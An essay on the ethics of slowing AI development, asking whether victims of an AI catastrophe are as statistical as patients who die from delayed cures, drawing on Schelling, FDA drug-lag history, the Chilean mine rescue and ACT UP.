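# Are the victims of an AI catastrophe any more visible than the victims of delayed cures?

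## Identified victims, statistical victims and the dispute over slowing AI

One argument against slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence is that delay kills patients nobody sees, because the treatments that would have saved them do not arrive in time. Supporters of a slowdown answer that the people an AI catastrophe would kill are just as hard to see when the decision is made.

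Both claims rely on an older distinction from economics between identifiable victims and those who appear only as numbers in a forecast.

### Forgone cures and AI catastrophes

Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, argues that AI is already helping physicians treat patients and that speculation about what might happen is no reason to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger benefit. He expects that superintelligence, roughly AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. Without it, about 170,000 people will continue to die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

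A *forgone cure* is a treatment that would have existed in time to save someone if nobody had slowed AI development. A death results from a forgone cure only if AI would have led to the treatment, the treatment would have reached the patient in time, and the slowdown is what prevented this. Any of these conditions can fail. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris says that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, then asks whether the technology can do what its promoters promise. If it cannot, a slowdown does not deprive cancer patients of a cure, however many of them die while it lasts.

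An *AI catastrophe* here means human extinction caused by AI, or a takeover in which humans permanently lose control to it. People who have thought hard about its probability disagree widely; Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. They also disagree about its form. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes both a quick version, in which a rogue system acts against humanity, and a gradual one, in which people slowly lose control of events.

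An AI takeover might leave survivors, perhaps billions of them. The essay *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future* warns that people who think only about extinction may end up protecting little more than the survival of human bodies. A survivor who has lost all say over the future is also a victim of the catastrophe, but a count of deaths would leave that person out.

The *seen-unseen argument* is that policy gives too much weight to the visible harms of a new technology and too little to the invisible harms of blocking it. Critics of drug regulators have long made this complaint about slow approvals, and opponents of an AI slowdown now make it about delaying cures that AI might bring. The *symmetry reply* is that the victims of an AI catastrophe are unseen too, so the contrast favours neither side.

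### The girl with brown hair and the 33 miners

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the terms in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes its best-known passage. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers would flood the post office with small donations. If the hospitals of Massachusetts were going to decline without a sales tax, causing a slight rise in preventable deaths, few people would give money. The girl is an identified life, while the extra hospital deaths are statistical lives, meaning real people whom nobody can identify when the decision is made.

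Schelling did not think the donors were simply confused. Econlib recounts another of his examples, in which a community spends millions to save someone trapped in a mine but balks at spending $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling held that this is not economically irrational, because abandoning a known person in distress differs from running a small risk on the road. Experiments have partly confirmed that people behave as he described, and philosophers still disagree about whether they should.

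The San José mine in northern Chile is a real example. It collapsed on 5 August 2010 with 33 men inside, 622 metres down. The rescue took about ten weeks and involved three drilling teams, most of the Chilean government and NASA. *Miners rescue operation cost between 10 and 20 million US dollars* (MercoPress, 2010) reports that President Sebastián Piñera put the cost in that range, with a third coming from private companies and the rest from the treasury and the state copper company, Codelco. Piñera said every peso was well spent.

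Safety measures cheaper than the rescue had gone unfunded. When the trapped Chilean miners tried to climb out through the ventilation shafts, they found that the ladders the company was supposed to install were missing. The owner already had a record of safety violations, fines and accidents, including eight deaths. Global Issues' *Chilean Miners Rescue May Mark a Watershed in Workplace Safety* (2010) reported that, even as the rescue capsule was bringing men up, critics complained that the spectacle had crowded out concern about conditions in the mine.

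The rescue cost roughly 300,000 to 600,000 dollars a man, far less than governments will often pay to prevent one death on the roads. The case became a stock example because nobody found the money for ladders while the future victims were unknown, but a great deal of money became available once 33 men could be shown on television.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes the effect as a stronger inclination to help people identified as being *at high risk* of great harm, so a name or a face does not by itself make someone an identified victim. Before the collapse, the company's payroll listed the name of every man who worked at San José, but the men were statistical victims because nobody knew which of them would be underground when the rock gave way.

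In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström writes about his own prospects of living from 58 to 65 rather than dying before then in an AI apocalypse. This attaches the danger to a particular person, but it does not show that he is at higher risk than anyone else. A patient with a terminal diagnosis comes closer to being an identified victim, since a doctor can say who is going to die and roughly when. But the doctor cannot say whether faster AI development would have produced a drug in time, and so whether the patient is a victim of the slowdown or only of the disease.

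### Whether anyone will die, and who

The word "statistical" runs together two things a decision-maker may not know. One is whether anybody will die at all. The other is who.

A death can be certain even when nobody knows who the victim will be. In an example of Żuradzki's, five women are in danger and a rescuer can save either Alice or one of the other four. If the rescuer chooses Alice, one of the remaining four is certain to die, but the rescuer does not know which. A large construction project can be nearly as certain to kill somebody, and its planners still approve it without knowing who will die.

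A second mining example has both uncertainties. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines one trapped miner who will die without an expensive rescue, and 100 other miners whose risk of death would each fall by almost one percentage point if the money were spent on safety instead. The two options save about the same number of lives on average. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 100 faces a 1% risk, that the safety measures would remove it, and that the accidents are independent. Without the measures, the *expected deaths*, meaning the number of miners at risk multiplied by each one's chance of dying, come to one. But there is about a 37% chance that none of them would die, and some chance that two or three would.

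Suppose instead that the hundred men all work under a single roof, which has a 1% chance of falling and killing every one of them. Each man's risk is still 1%, and expected deaths are still one. But 99 times in 100 nobody dies, and in the remaining case the victims are certain to be all hundred men. Economists call a risk that strikes everyone together or no one a *correlated risk*.

Extinction is like the single roof in that nobody knows whether it will happen, but if it does, its victims are everyone alive at the time. If a takeover would leave survivors, both whether it will happen and who its victims would be are uncertain. Forgone cures are more complicated. Very many people will almost certainly die of disease in the coming years, but nobody knows whether AI would have saved any of them, by what date, or which of them would have lived long enough to benefit.

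Victims of an AI catastrophe and victims of delayed cures are both "statistical victims" in the ordinary sense that the decision-maker cannot pick them out, but the term covers different kinds of ignorance. Theories of risk differ on whether that difference should matter morally.

### Before the decision and after the event

A person who can't be identified before an event may be easy to identify afterward. Philosophers use *ex ante* for judging a choice by each person's prospects before the event, and *ex post* for judging it by how people actually fare. Żuradzki uses the same terms to sort victims and beneficiaries by when, if ever, anyone could learn who they are.

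Some victims are identified from the start, like the trapped miner. Others can be identified only afterwards, like a worker who falls from a bridge during construction, whom its planners could not have named in advance. For a third group, the facts that would identify them exist, but nobody can obtain them. For a fourth, there may be no such facts. Żuradzki suggests that this may be true after a mass vaccination, because who would have died without it would have depended on chance events that never took place. He uses the word "statistical" only for this last group, which is narrower than the usual meaning, and adds that none of the experiments he knows of has distinguished between these groups.

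People who die because a cure was forgone probably belong in one of the last two groups. Their names and causes of death will be on record, but to tell which of them the cure would have saved, we would have to know what drug a laboratory would have found with AI systems that nobody built, and when it would have reached a given hospital. The people whom a slowdown might save are no easier to identify. If governments slow AI and no catastrophe follows, the slowdown may have saved everyone or no one, and later events may not show which.

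If the catastrophe happened as a takeover that left survivors, they could in principle count and name the dead. If it caused extinction, the victims would be everyone, and nobody would be left to identify them.

### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use a figure called the *value of a statistical life* to decide how much to spend on protecting people they cannot identify. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would pay 700 dollars to eliminate it. Together they would pay 7 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is 7 million dollars. Dividing the 700 dollars one person would pay by the 0.0001 risk it removes gives the same figure.

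Each of the 10,000 has put a price only on a small reduction in danger, not on staying alive, which was the point of the idea. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the idea to a 1950 plan for bombing the Soviet Union, drawn up by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The plan relied on large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. RAND's analysts had given the crews' lives a weight of zero because they saw no way to put a number on them, and the Air Force was furious. Eighteen years later, Schelling got round the problem by asking what it is worth to reduce the *probability* of death, and letting the people who might die answer.

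The method suits small risks. Someone who would pay 700 dollars to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death will not agree to certain death for 7 million dollars, and most people would not agree to it for any sum. The price per unit of risk also rises with the danger, because money is of little use to a person who will probably be dead. Irving's 50% is far larger than 1 in 10,000, so scaling up the small-risk figure would not give what anyone would pay to avoid it.

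In 1978 the philosopher John Broome built a puzzle on this, which Hammitt and Treich (2007) retell in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*. A public project will kill some people. While nobody knows who they are, each person faces a small risk and would accept modest compensation for it, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. Once the names are known, no sum would compensate the people on the list, and the same project, with the same number of deaths, fails however large its benefits. Hammitt and Treich show that this conflict can arise whenever information reveals that some people face higher risks than others, even if nobody is certain to die. They also find that cost-benefit analysis does not generally favour identified lives, because the result depends on what the new information is about and how the analyst measures compensation. They turn to politics to explain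 why the public seems to favour the trapped miner.

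## The case that delay has the unseen victims

Critics of drug regulation also offer a political explanation for why visible victims get more attention. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. FDA officials can err by approving a drug that harms people, or by rejecting or delaying one that would help. Patients can die either way, but critics argue that only the first mistake gets officials into trouble.

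### Why a regulator might be too cautious

*Deadly Overcaution*, published around 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out the argument at length. If a drug turns out to have dangerous side effects, the victims know what hurt them, newspapers report it, and Congress demands an explanation from the officials who approved it. If the FDA spends two more years asking for data on a good drug, the patients who die in the meantime have usually never heard of the drug. They know only that their doctors have nothing left to offer. Their families don't complain to the FDA because they don't know it played any part.

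Critics call these patients the *invisible graveyard*. The AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA in 1988 were an exception because they had organised and knew what they were waiting for.

Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising it for approving one had been too frequent to count. The pharmacologist William Wardell gives an example in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*. In 1974 the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Wardell considered the approval at least six years overdue, and 13 well-controlled studies supported it, but a House subcommittee accused the agency of breaking the law by granting it.

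The FDA got many of its powers from a disaster with visible victims. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and she later received a presidential medal. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. But thalidomide's problem was safety, and the FDA's existing powers had been enough to keep it off the US market. Over the next five years, the agency's average review time for an application rose from seven months to thirty.

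Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law a second and bigger tragedy. They argue that people have been dying for six decades because the law led companies to develop and sell fewer useful drugs, and that hardly anyone has heard of this. The law may not be the only cause. Gieringer (1985) points out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that the fall in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and that other countries saw a similar fall.

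Schmidt's complaint also went out of date when Congress held hearings on slow approvals in 1979. A House subcommittee asked Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate. So politicians can take an interest in patients nobody can name, although in this case it took them 17 years. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) gives some support to the critics' account of the incentives. It lists intense scrutiny from Congress and consumer groups among the reasons for long approval times, along with the FDA's own conservative approach.

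### Where the beta-blocker estimates come from

The critics' favourite example is beta blockers, a family of drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000) gives the usual chronology. Propranolol became available in Europe in 1965. The FDA first approved it in 1968, but did not approve it for its most important uses, high blood pressure and angina, until 1978.

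Other sources give earlier dates. According to GAO, propranolol was available in the United States from November 1967, and for high blood pressure from June 1976, still more than seven years later than in Britain. For angina, GAO gives 1967 and Wardell gives 1974.

American patients did not always have to wait for these approvals. Once a drug is on the market for one purpose, doctors may prescribe it for others. *Current Medical Practice and the Food and Drug Administration* (1974) compared how hospitals used three drugs with the uses on their labels, and found that 64.7% of propranolol prescriptions were for uses the FDA had not approved. Counting every death up to the approval date as a death from delay therefore gives too high a total.

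The most common estimate is that the delay caused 10,000 deaths a year. Econlib applies it to beta blockers in general, which it says reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. The number comes from Wardell, who was writing about one beta blocker, practolol, which was still not on sale in the United States in 1979. He estimated that it would save at least 10,000 lives a year if doctors used it optimally in patients who had had heart attacks, which is a projection rather than a count of past deaths.

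Practolol was also dangerous. Gieringer lists it among the worst drug accidents since 1950, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain. Wardell knew about the side effects and thought them controllable and small compared with the benefit. Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, took the opposite view of beta blockers as a class. He said that some might cause tumours, and that the agency had spared Americans a potentially dangerous exposure by insisting on long animal studies.

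The evidence for another beta blocker, timolol, is better. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after publication of a study showing that it worked. The agency itself estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer calculates that the seven-month delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. If the delay is counted from 1974, when Wardell thought there was already clinical evidence that beta blockers could prevent second heart attacks, it is seven years long and the loss is 45,000 to 70,000 lives.

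The larger estimate assumes that the evidence of 1974 was good enough to act on. It also doesn't account for patients whose doctors might have given them propranolol instead, though Gieringer says doctors were usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unproven use. A 2018 column in The New American gives a figure of 100,000 deaths, apparently by multiplying a higher estimate of the drug's benefit, 17,000 lives a year, by about six years.

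Gieringer also tried to estimate how many deaths delay causes across all drugs. From mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts, he judged that new drugs had lowered the US death rate by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or roughly two to four per 100,000 each year. A country that gets every drug a year late is always one year behind in this decline. In a population of about 200 million, a one-year delay therefore means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 in a decade. Average approval times for important drugs were between 8 and 19 months, which gives 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

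He compared this with the harm that American caution had prevented. Based on drug accidents in countries with looser rules, he estimated that harm at about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Even his lowest estimate of the harm from delay is higher than his highest estimate of the harm prevented. He acknowledged that the numbers were rough. The calculation assumes that each month of delay postpones all of a drug's later benefits by a month, but some drugs for high blood pressure were barely used for years after approval, until a public education campaign created demand.

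Most of these estimates come from people who wanted to limit the FDA's powers. Tabarrok, who thought the delays had probably caused tens of thousands of deaths, acknowledged that nobody had done a large study of the question. The firmest figure is the FDA's own estimate for timolol, which implies thousands of deaths even if only the seven months after the study are counted. The beta-blocker delay did get some press attention. Gieringer cites a Wall Street Journal editorial of November 1981, headed "100,000 Killed", which drew a reply from the FDA's commissioner.

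*Deadly Overcaution* proposed making such deaths visible by publishing an estimate each time the FDA approves an important drug. Its example is misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. The FDA believed these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year, and the drug reportedly prevented about 94% of them. The FDA's review lasted nine and a half months, during which the drug might have saved 8,000 to 15,000 people.

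This sounds too high, since few patients would have taken misoprostol in its first months on sale. The Competitive Enterprise Institute answers that without the review, the number of people taking the drug would have reached its eventual level nine and a half months earlier. When the author suggested such an audit to Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner, Young agreed that someone could do the calculations but thought that outsiders should study the matter.

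### From drugs to AI models

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the same reasoning to AI in his essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) quotes its claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen wrote that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but somebody stopped that AI from existing. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, the essay describes medicine as being in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix.

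Calling this murder goes further than the critics of the FDA need to. They argue that officials respond to the blame they expect, and that argument holds even if the officials mean well. Murder normally involves an intent to kill, but a legislator who votes to slow AI may be trying to save lives and may be mistaken about how.

Axios thought the manifesto would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if Andreessen hadn't added a list of "enemies" that included existential risk and tech ethics. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* accused him of fighting a straw man, and observed that venture capitalists like him stand to gain most from limiting the conversation about AI.

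His financial interest does not make him wrong, but it points to a difference between the two cases. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the maker of misoprostol says nothing about the months of review because it does not want to antagonise the agency its business depends on. AI investors complain about delay publicly and at length. The patients who might benefit from AI are as anonymous as those who might have taken timolol, but they have rich and prominent people speaking for them.

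The comparison with drugs became part of a policy dispute in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted such models released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He was talking about protecting business and government networks from cyberattacks, not about human extinction, and the example was Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

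Opponents answered with the history of the FDA. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* begins with the approvals of propranolol in 1968 and 1978. It argues that the FDA is overcautious because people blame it for a drug's unexpected effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting. It also argues that an agency that had to approve AI models would behave the same way.

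The article also gives two reasons why delaying AI could be worse than delaying a drug. First, a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete after 10 to 15 months, so a slow review could use up most of the model's useful life. Second, a general-purpose model isn't limited to particular diseases as a drug is. It can help with reading scans, finding new drugs and matching patients to clinical trials, as well as with work outside medicine, so delaying one model could delay many kinds of progress at once. The article concludes that any assessment of a model's safety should include the lives lost by waiting for it.

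Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance makes a similar case in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He quotes an older description of the "fearful regulator", who does not understand a new technology and demands unnecessary tests "in order to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong". In *Washington Should Let America’s AI Flourish*, Ginn objects that regulating in advance "focuses on visible risks".

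The beta-blocker estimates are for drugs that European doctors were already prescribing, and researchers could measure how many deaths those drugs prevented. Nobody can measure that for a treatment that AI has not yet discovered. If the whole world slowed down together, there would also be no other country to compare with. The number of deaths from an AI slowdown is therefore far less certain than the number from the timolol delay, and any deaths would be even harder to see.

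The White House's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary testing framework, not a formal approval system. But Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the White House's later use of export controls against Anthropic turned this framework into "a licensing system in disguise".

### The premises of the argument

Against a slowdown intended to prevent an AI catastrophe, the seen-unseen argument runs as follows:

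1. The public and policymakers give more weight to deaths they can see than to an equal number they cannot.
2. Deaths in an AI catastrophe are seen, while deaths caused by delaying AI are unseen.
3. Therefore, policy leans further towards delay than it would if everyone's death counted equally.

There is a good case for the second premise, though supporters of the symmetry reply reject it. Most people have seen an AI catastrophe on screen many times. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, reports Andreessen's complaint that the myth of Prometheus, in modern versions such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator, "haunts our nightmares". Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, and in these later stories too, someone acquires a dangerous power and people suffer for it. A voter who hears that AI might kill everyone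 can already picture it, and news coverage can supply more images.

A death from a forgone cure is much harder to imagine than a death from an AI catastrophe. If somebody dies of heart failure in 2035 because a slowdown in 2027 delayed a treatment, the death certificate will list heart failure. The family will blame the disease, or perhaps the hospital, and will have no reason to think of a vote eight years earlier. The New American says that when patients die waiting for the FDA, people attribute their deaths to "the state of medicine".

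This defence shows that people can easily picture the catastrophe, but not that they can identify its victims, since a person can imagine a city in ruins without knowing anybody who lives there. The argument works only if vivid events attract the same extra concern as identified victims, or at least some extra concern of their own.

Even if the bias is real, other pressures may push policy the other way. *An FDA for AI* recounts that the Trump administration had favoured a "try-first" approach to AI from its first day, and that after Hassett's remark the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". Commercial interests or rivalry with China can lead a government to move faster on AI than an even-handed count of deaths would justify, even if it fears AI more than that count warrants.

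A bias towards delay also doesn't show that delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Suppose people count each visible death as two, and a policy would prevent 1,000 visible deaths but cause 1,500 invisible ones. They compare 2,000 with 1,500 and adopt it, and 500 more people die than would have died without it. If the policy would cause only 400 invisible deaths, they would still adopt it with the same bias, and they would be right. Kelsey's agency may have been too cautious overall, but she was right to hold up thalidomide. Finding out which case a slowdown resembles requires estimating both the deaths it would prevent and the deaths it would cause, as Bostrom attempts with a model of life expectancy.

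## The reply that catastrophe victims are statistical too

The seen-unseen argument works only if the victims of an AI catastrophe are more visible than the victims of delay. According to the symmetry reply, they aren't, because when a laboratory or a government decides what to do about AI, nobody can name anyone who will die as a result, whichever way the decision goes.

Writers on extinction have made part of this case, usually to explain why people neglect the danger. Quist (2019), in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, discusses *End Times*, a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh about eight threats to humanity, including AI. Quist attributes some of the neglect to people's inability to scale up the great empathy they feel for one identified victim to millions or billions. Remmelt (2023), in *Anchoring focalism and the Identifiable victim effect*, lists the same effect among the biases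 that distort judgements about extinction from AI. Both suggest that catastrophe victims attract less concern than a single person in trouble. The symmetry reply needs a comparison with patients waiting for cures, which neither author makes.

### Nobody to name on either side

Step by step, the reply is:

1. People feel extra concern for a victim when they know which particular person is at high risk.
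2. When a laboratory decides to build a more powerful AI system, or a government decides to let it, nobody knows which people the decision will kill, or whether it will kill anyone.
3. When a government decides to slow AI, nobody knows which people that decision will kill either.
4. Therefore, extra concern for identified victims favours neither group, and it cannot be what tilts policy towards delay.

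Suppose a parliament is voting on a two-year slowdown in AI development. For each citizen, an expert could estimate how much the slowdown would reduce the chance that AI kills them and how much it would increase the chance that they die for lack of a treatment. The increase would be larger for an 80-year-old with heart disease than for a healthy child. But the expert could not identify anyone who would certainly die from either cause.

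Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence fairly soon already treats the two dangers this way. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die during the operation. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The same patient faces both dangers, so neither has a more visible victim. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either group of victims being harder to see, so the symmetry reply, even if correct, doesn't undermine it.

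### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

As it stands, the reply proves too much. When the FDA approves a drug, nobody can name the patients it will harm, and the patients who will die waiting for a drug are usually just as anonymous. If being anonymous at the time of the decision were enough to make two groups equally unseen, the FDA's critics would have had no grounds to complain that one group is more visible than the other.

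The critics can answer that officials look ahead, and that an official who expects injured patients to appear later, with names and angry relatives, has a reason to be cautious now. Nobody in Germany could have named thalidomide's victims in 1957, but within a few years parents could point to their children.

Extinction would leave nobody to identify its victims, so an official who worried only about blame would have nothing to fear from it. The symmetry reply therefore needs to add that the victims of extinction are anonymous when officials decide and, unlike the victims of a bad drug, remain anonymous afterward.

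*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also rejects the comparison with drugs, on the grounds that the risks of AI are global and those of a drug are localised. It focuses on the stakes, arguing that AI's potential benefits could justify the risk of extinction only if that risk were negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. But whether a disaster is global or localised also affects what people can see. A localised disaster leaves most people unharmed, and they are the ones who report it, hold hearings and demand stricter rules.

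The four cases compare as follows:

| | Can anyone name the victims beforehand? | Can anyone name them afterwards? | Can anyone trace the deaths to the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drug | No | Usually, if the injury is distinctive | Usually, if the injury is distinctive |
| Late drug | Rarely | They can name the dead, but not those the drug would have saved | Only as an estimate for the whole group |
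| AI extinction | Only as "everyone" | No, because nobody is left | No |
| AI takeover with survivors | No | Perhaps, if survivors can keep records | Perhaps, if survivors learn which system was responsible |

Thalidomide's victims were easy to recognise because their injuries were unusual. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, nobody can tell which attacks it caused, and its victims may be as hard to identify as those of a drug that was delayed. So even in medicine, the harm from approving drugs too readily is not always visible.

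The reply is weakest for a takeover that leaves survivors, who might be able to name the dead and the laboratory that built the system. An official who expected to live among them might fear their anger, much as a regulator fears the families of patients injured by a drug. How much this matters depends on whether people who had lost control to an AI could still hold anyone to account.

### Picturing an event without knowing its victims

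Films have already shown people what an AI catastrophe would look like, so someone defending the seen-unseen argument might say that the victims' names don't matter. But the films only make the event vivid, which is different from identifying its victims. A transplant patient whom the public knows only by a case number is identified, although nobody can picture her. A trapped miner on television is both vivid and identified, which is one reason the two ideas are easy to confuse.

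Experiments suggest that identifying a victim matters even when it gives donors no new face or story to think about. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on charts and empathy, cites research which found that appeals work better when they say the victim "has been" chosen than when they say the victim "will be" chosen. If identification has an effect of its own, a vivid catastrophe with no identified victims would lack that effect and would have to move people through its vividness alone.

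It is also doubtful that an AI catastrophe is the more vivid of the two dangers. Walsh applies the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to overweight what stands out in their own experience, and reaches the opposite conclusion from Andreessen. No living person has experienced an extinction, so in Walsh's view people treat the threat as unreal. But most adults have known somebody who died of cancer or heart disease. This makes the disease vivid to them, though not any part that delay might have played in the death.

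Pandemics were easy to picture before 2020, because there had been films about them and real warnings. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of Australia's parliament, lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that new diseases could spread quickly. Many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID arrived, so governments can do too little about a catastrophe even when it is easy to picture. This is only one case, and Leigh has other explanations for such neglect, including that each country hopes others will pay for protection that benefits everyone.

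Leigh adds that the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are "probabilistic and often invisible". If a government prevents one by improving its oversight of AI, nothing dramatic happens, and it can't show voters whom it saved. Critics of the FDA say that officials get no blame for the patients who die waiting. On Leigh's account, politicians also get no credit for the people they save by preventing a disaster. An official who thinks only about credit and blame would have little reason to prevent extinction, just as the critics think such an official has little reason to approve a useful drug.

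### The 1988 FDA protest and Yudkowsky's article

People on both sides of such disputes have tried to present their victims as identifiable people. On 11 October 1988, between 1,000 and 1,500 protesters gathered outside the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. According to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*, it was the first national action by the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which wanted the agency to speed up the development and approval of AIDS drugs. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the protesters were in a hurry because AIDS had already killed 45,000 Americans, and patients lived for an average of three years after diagnosis while a drug took about ten years to get approval.

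One of the chants began with a statistic, "Fifty-two will die today", but the organisers also gave reporters individuals to write about. Protesters lined up with signs naming their home states so that each journalist could interview someone from the area they covered. Others lay on the ground beneath cardboard tombstones. One epitaph read "I got the placebo", and Montalvo, writing for History.com, mentions another that read "Victim of F.D.A. red tape". David Wojnarowicz, a white artist, held a tombstone written in the voice of a person of color. According to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation's *1988 october 11 act up holds up fda*, it began "Dead. As a person of color" and went on to say that the dead person had been left out of drug trials.

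Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with a recent AIDS diagnosis, climbed the front of the building and hung a banner over the entrance. He did not expect to live another five years. The same day he appeared on CNN, where the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan astonished him by taking his side. Within a week, the FDA introduced a rule that promised faster approval of drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses. Staley later said that the agency gave in to almost all of ACT UP's demands within nine months.

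The protest supports the critics' view that officials respond to victims they can see, but it also shows that the victims of delay are sometimes visible. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the protest and then argues that nobody blames the FDA for the people who die while it delays effective treatments, even though a large crowd did so in front of television cameras in 1988.

ACT UP had an advantage that patients waiting for AI-made cures lack. Its members knew which drugs they wanted, and some stood outside the FDA selling dextran sulfate, a drug unavailable in the American system. Nobody can demand or smuggle in a particular treatment that AI has yet to discover.

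Even the protesters could not say which of them the FDA's delays would kill. Staley was an identified victim in the sense that he was a particular person at high risk, but he survived and was still giving interviews about the protest in 2023.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems. He expects that without a ban, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He quotes an email from his partner about her daughter Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day they saw how well OpenAI's GPT-4 had done on standardised tests. He writes of the grief of thinking that Nina will not get a chance to grow up. If countries adopted the ban, he says, "maybe Nina will live".

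Nina is a real, named child, and her story makes the danger easier to feel, but AI is no more likely to kill her than any other child. Yudkowsky soon moves from her to everyone else's children. He thinks governments will agree to something so drastic only if policymakers realise that "their own kids are going to die too".

Yudkowsky does not mention any patients in the article. He considers exempting AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, which might have covered some medical research, but says he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban at all.

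Governments have not adopted Yudkowsky's ban, and he did not expect them to. He was asking every country to stop building a technology, and to enforce this with airstrikes if necessary, while ACT UP was asking one agency to review drugs faster. The lack of a ban therefore doesn't show that dying patients move officials more than threatened children do.

### Patients who already have names

An opponent of slowing AI could object that the two groups are not equally anonymous, because many of the people who need new treatments are already ill. Bostrom notes that death is much closer for the elderly and the gravely ill than for most people. A hospital could list its cancer patients, but nobody could list the people who are especially likely to die in an AI catastrophe.

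Nobody could tell from the hospital's list which patients a slowdown will kill. Suppose 1,000 people have a cancer that will kill them all within three years unless a cure is found. If AI development continues at full speed, it has a 2% chance of producing a cure in time to save them all. If governments slow it, that chance falls to zero, so the slowdown causes 20 expected deaths. But there is a 98% chance that the slowdown makes no difference to any of the patients, because there would have been no cure in time anyway, and a 2% chance that all 1,000 die because of it.

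The operation for Schelling's six-year-old girl is sure to make a difference. The thousand patients are also at very high risk, but a decision about AI changes their chances only slightly. People may feel special concern for them because they are so ill, without seeing them as victims of a slowdown.

If the victims of delay were identifiable, the seen-unseen argument would face another problem. Its defenders say that policymakers neglect these victims because nobody can see them. They can't also rely on the victims being particular people in hospital beds, whose names and faces a campaigner could show to a parliament. Being identifiable might give the patients a stronger moral claim to help, but that would be a new argument for speed, based on their visibility.

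Defenders of the argument can better explain why the victims of delay get overlooked by saying that people see the patients but not the connection between their deaths and the policy.

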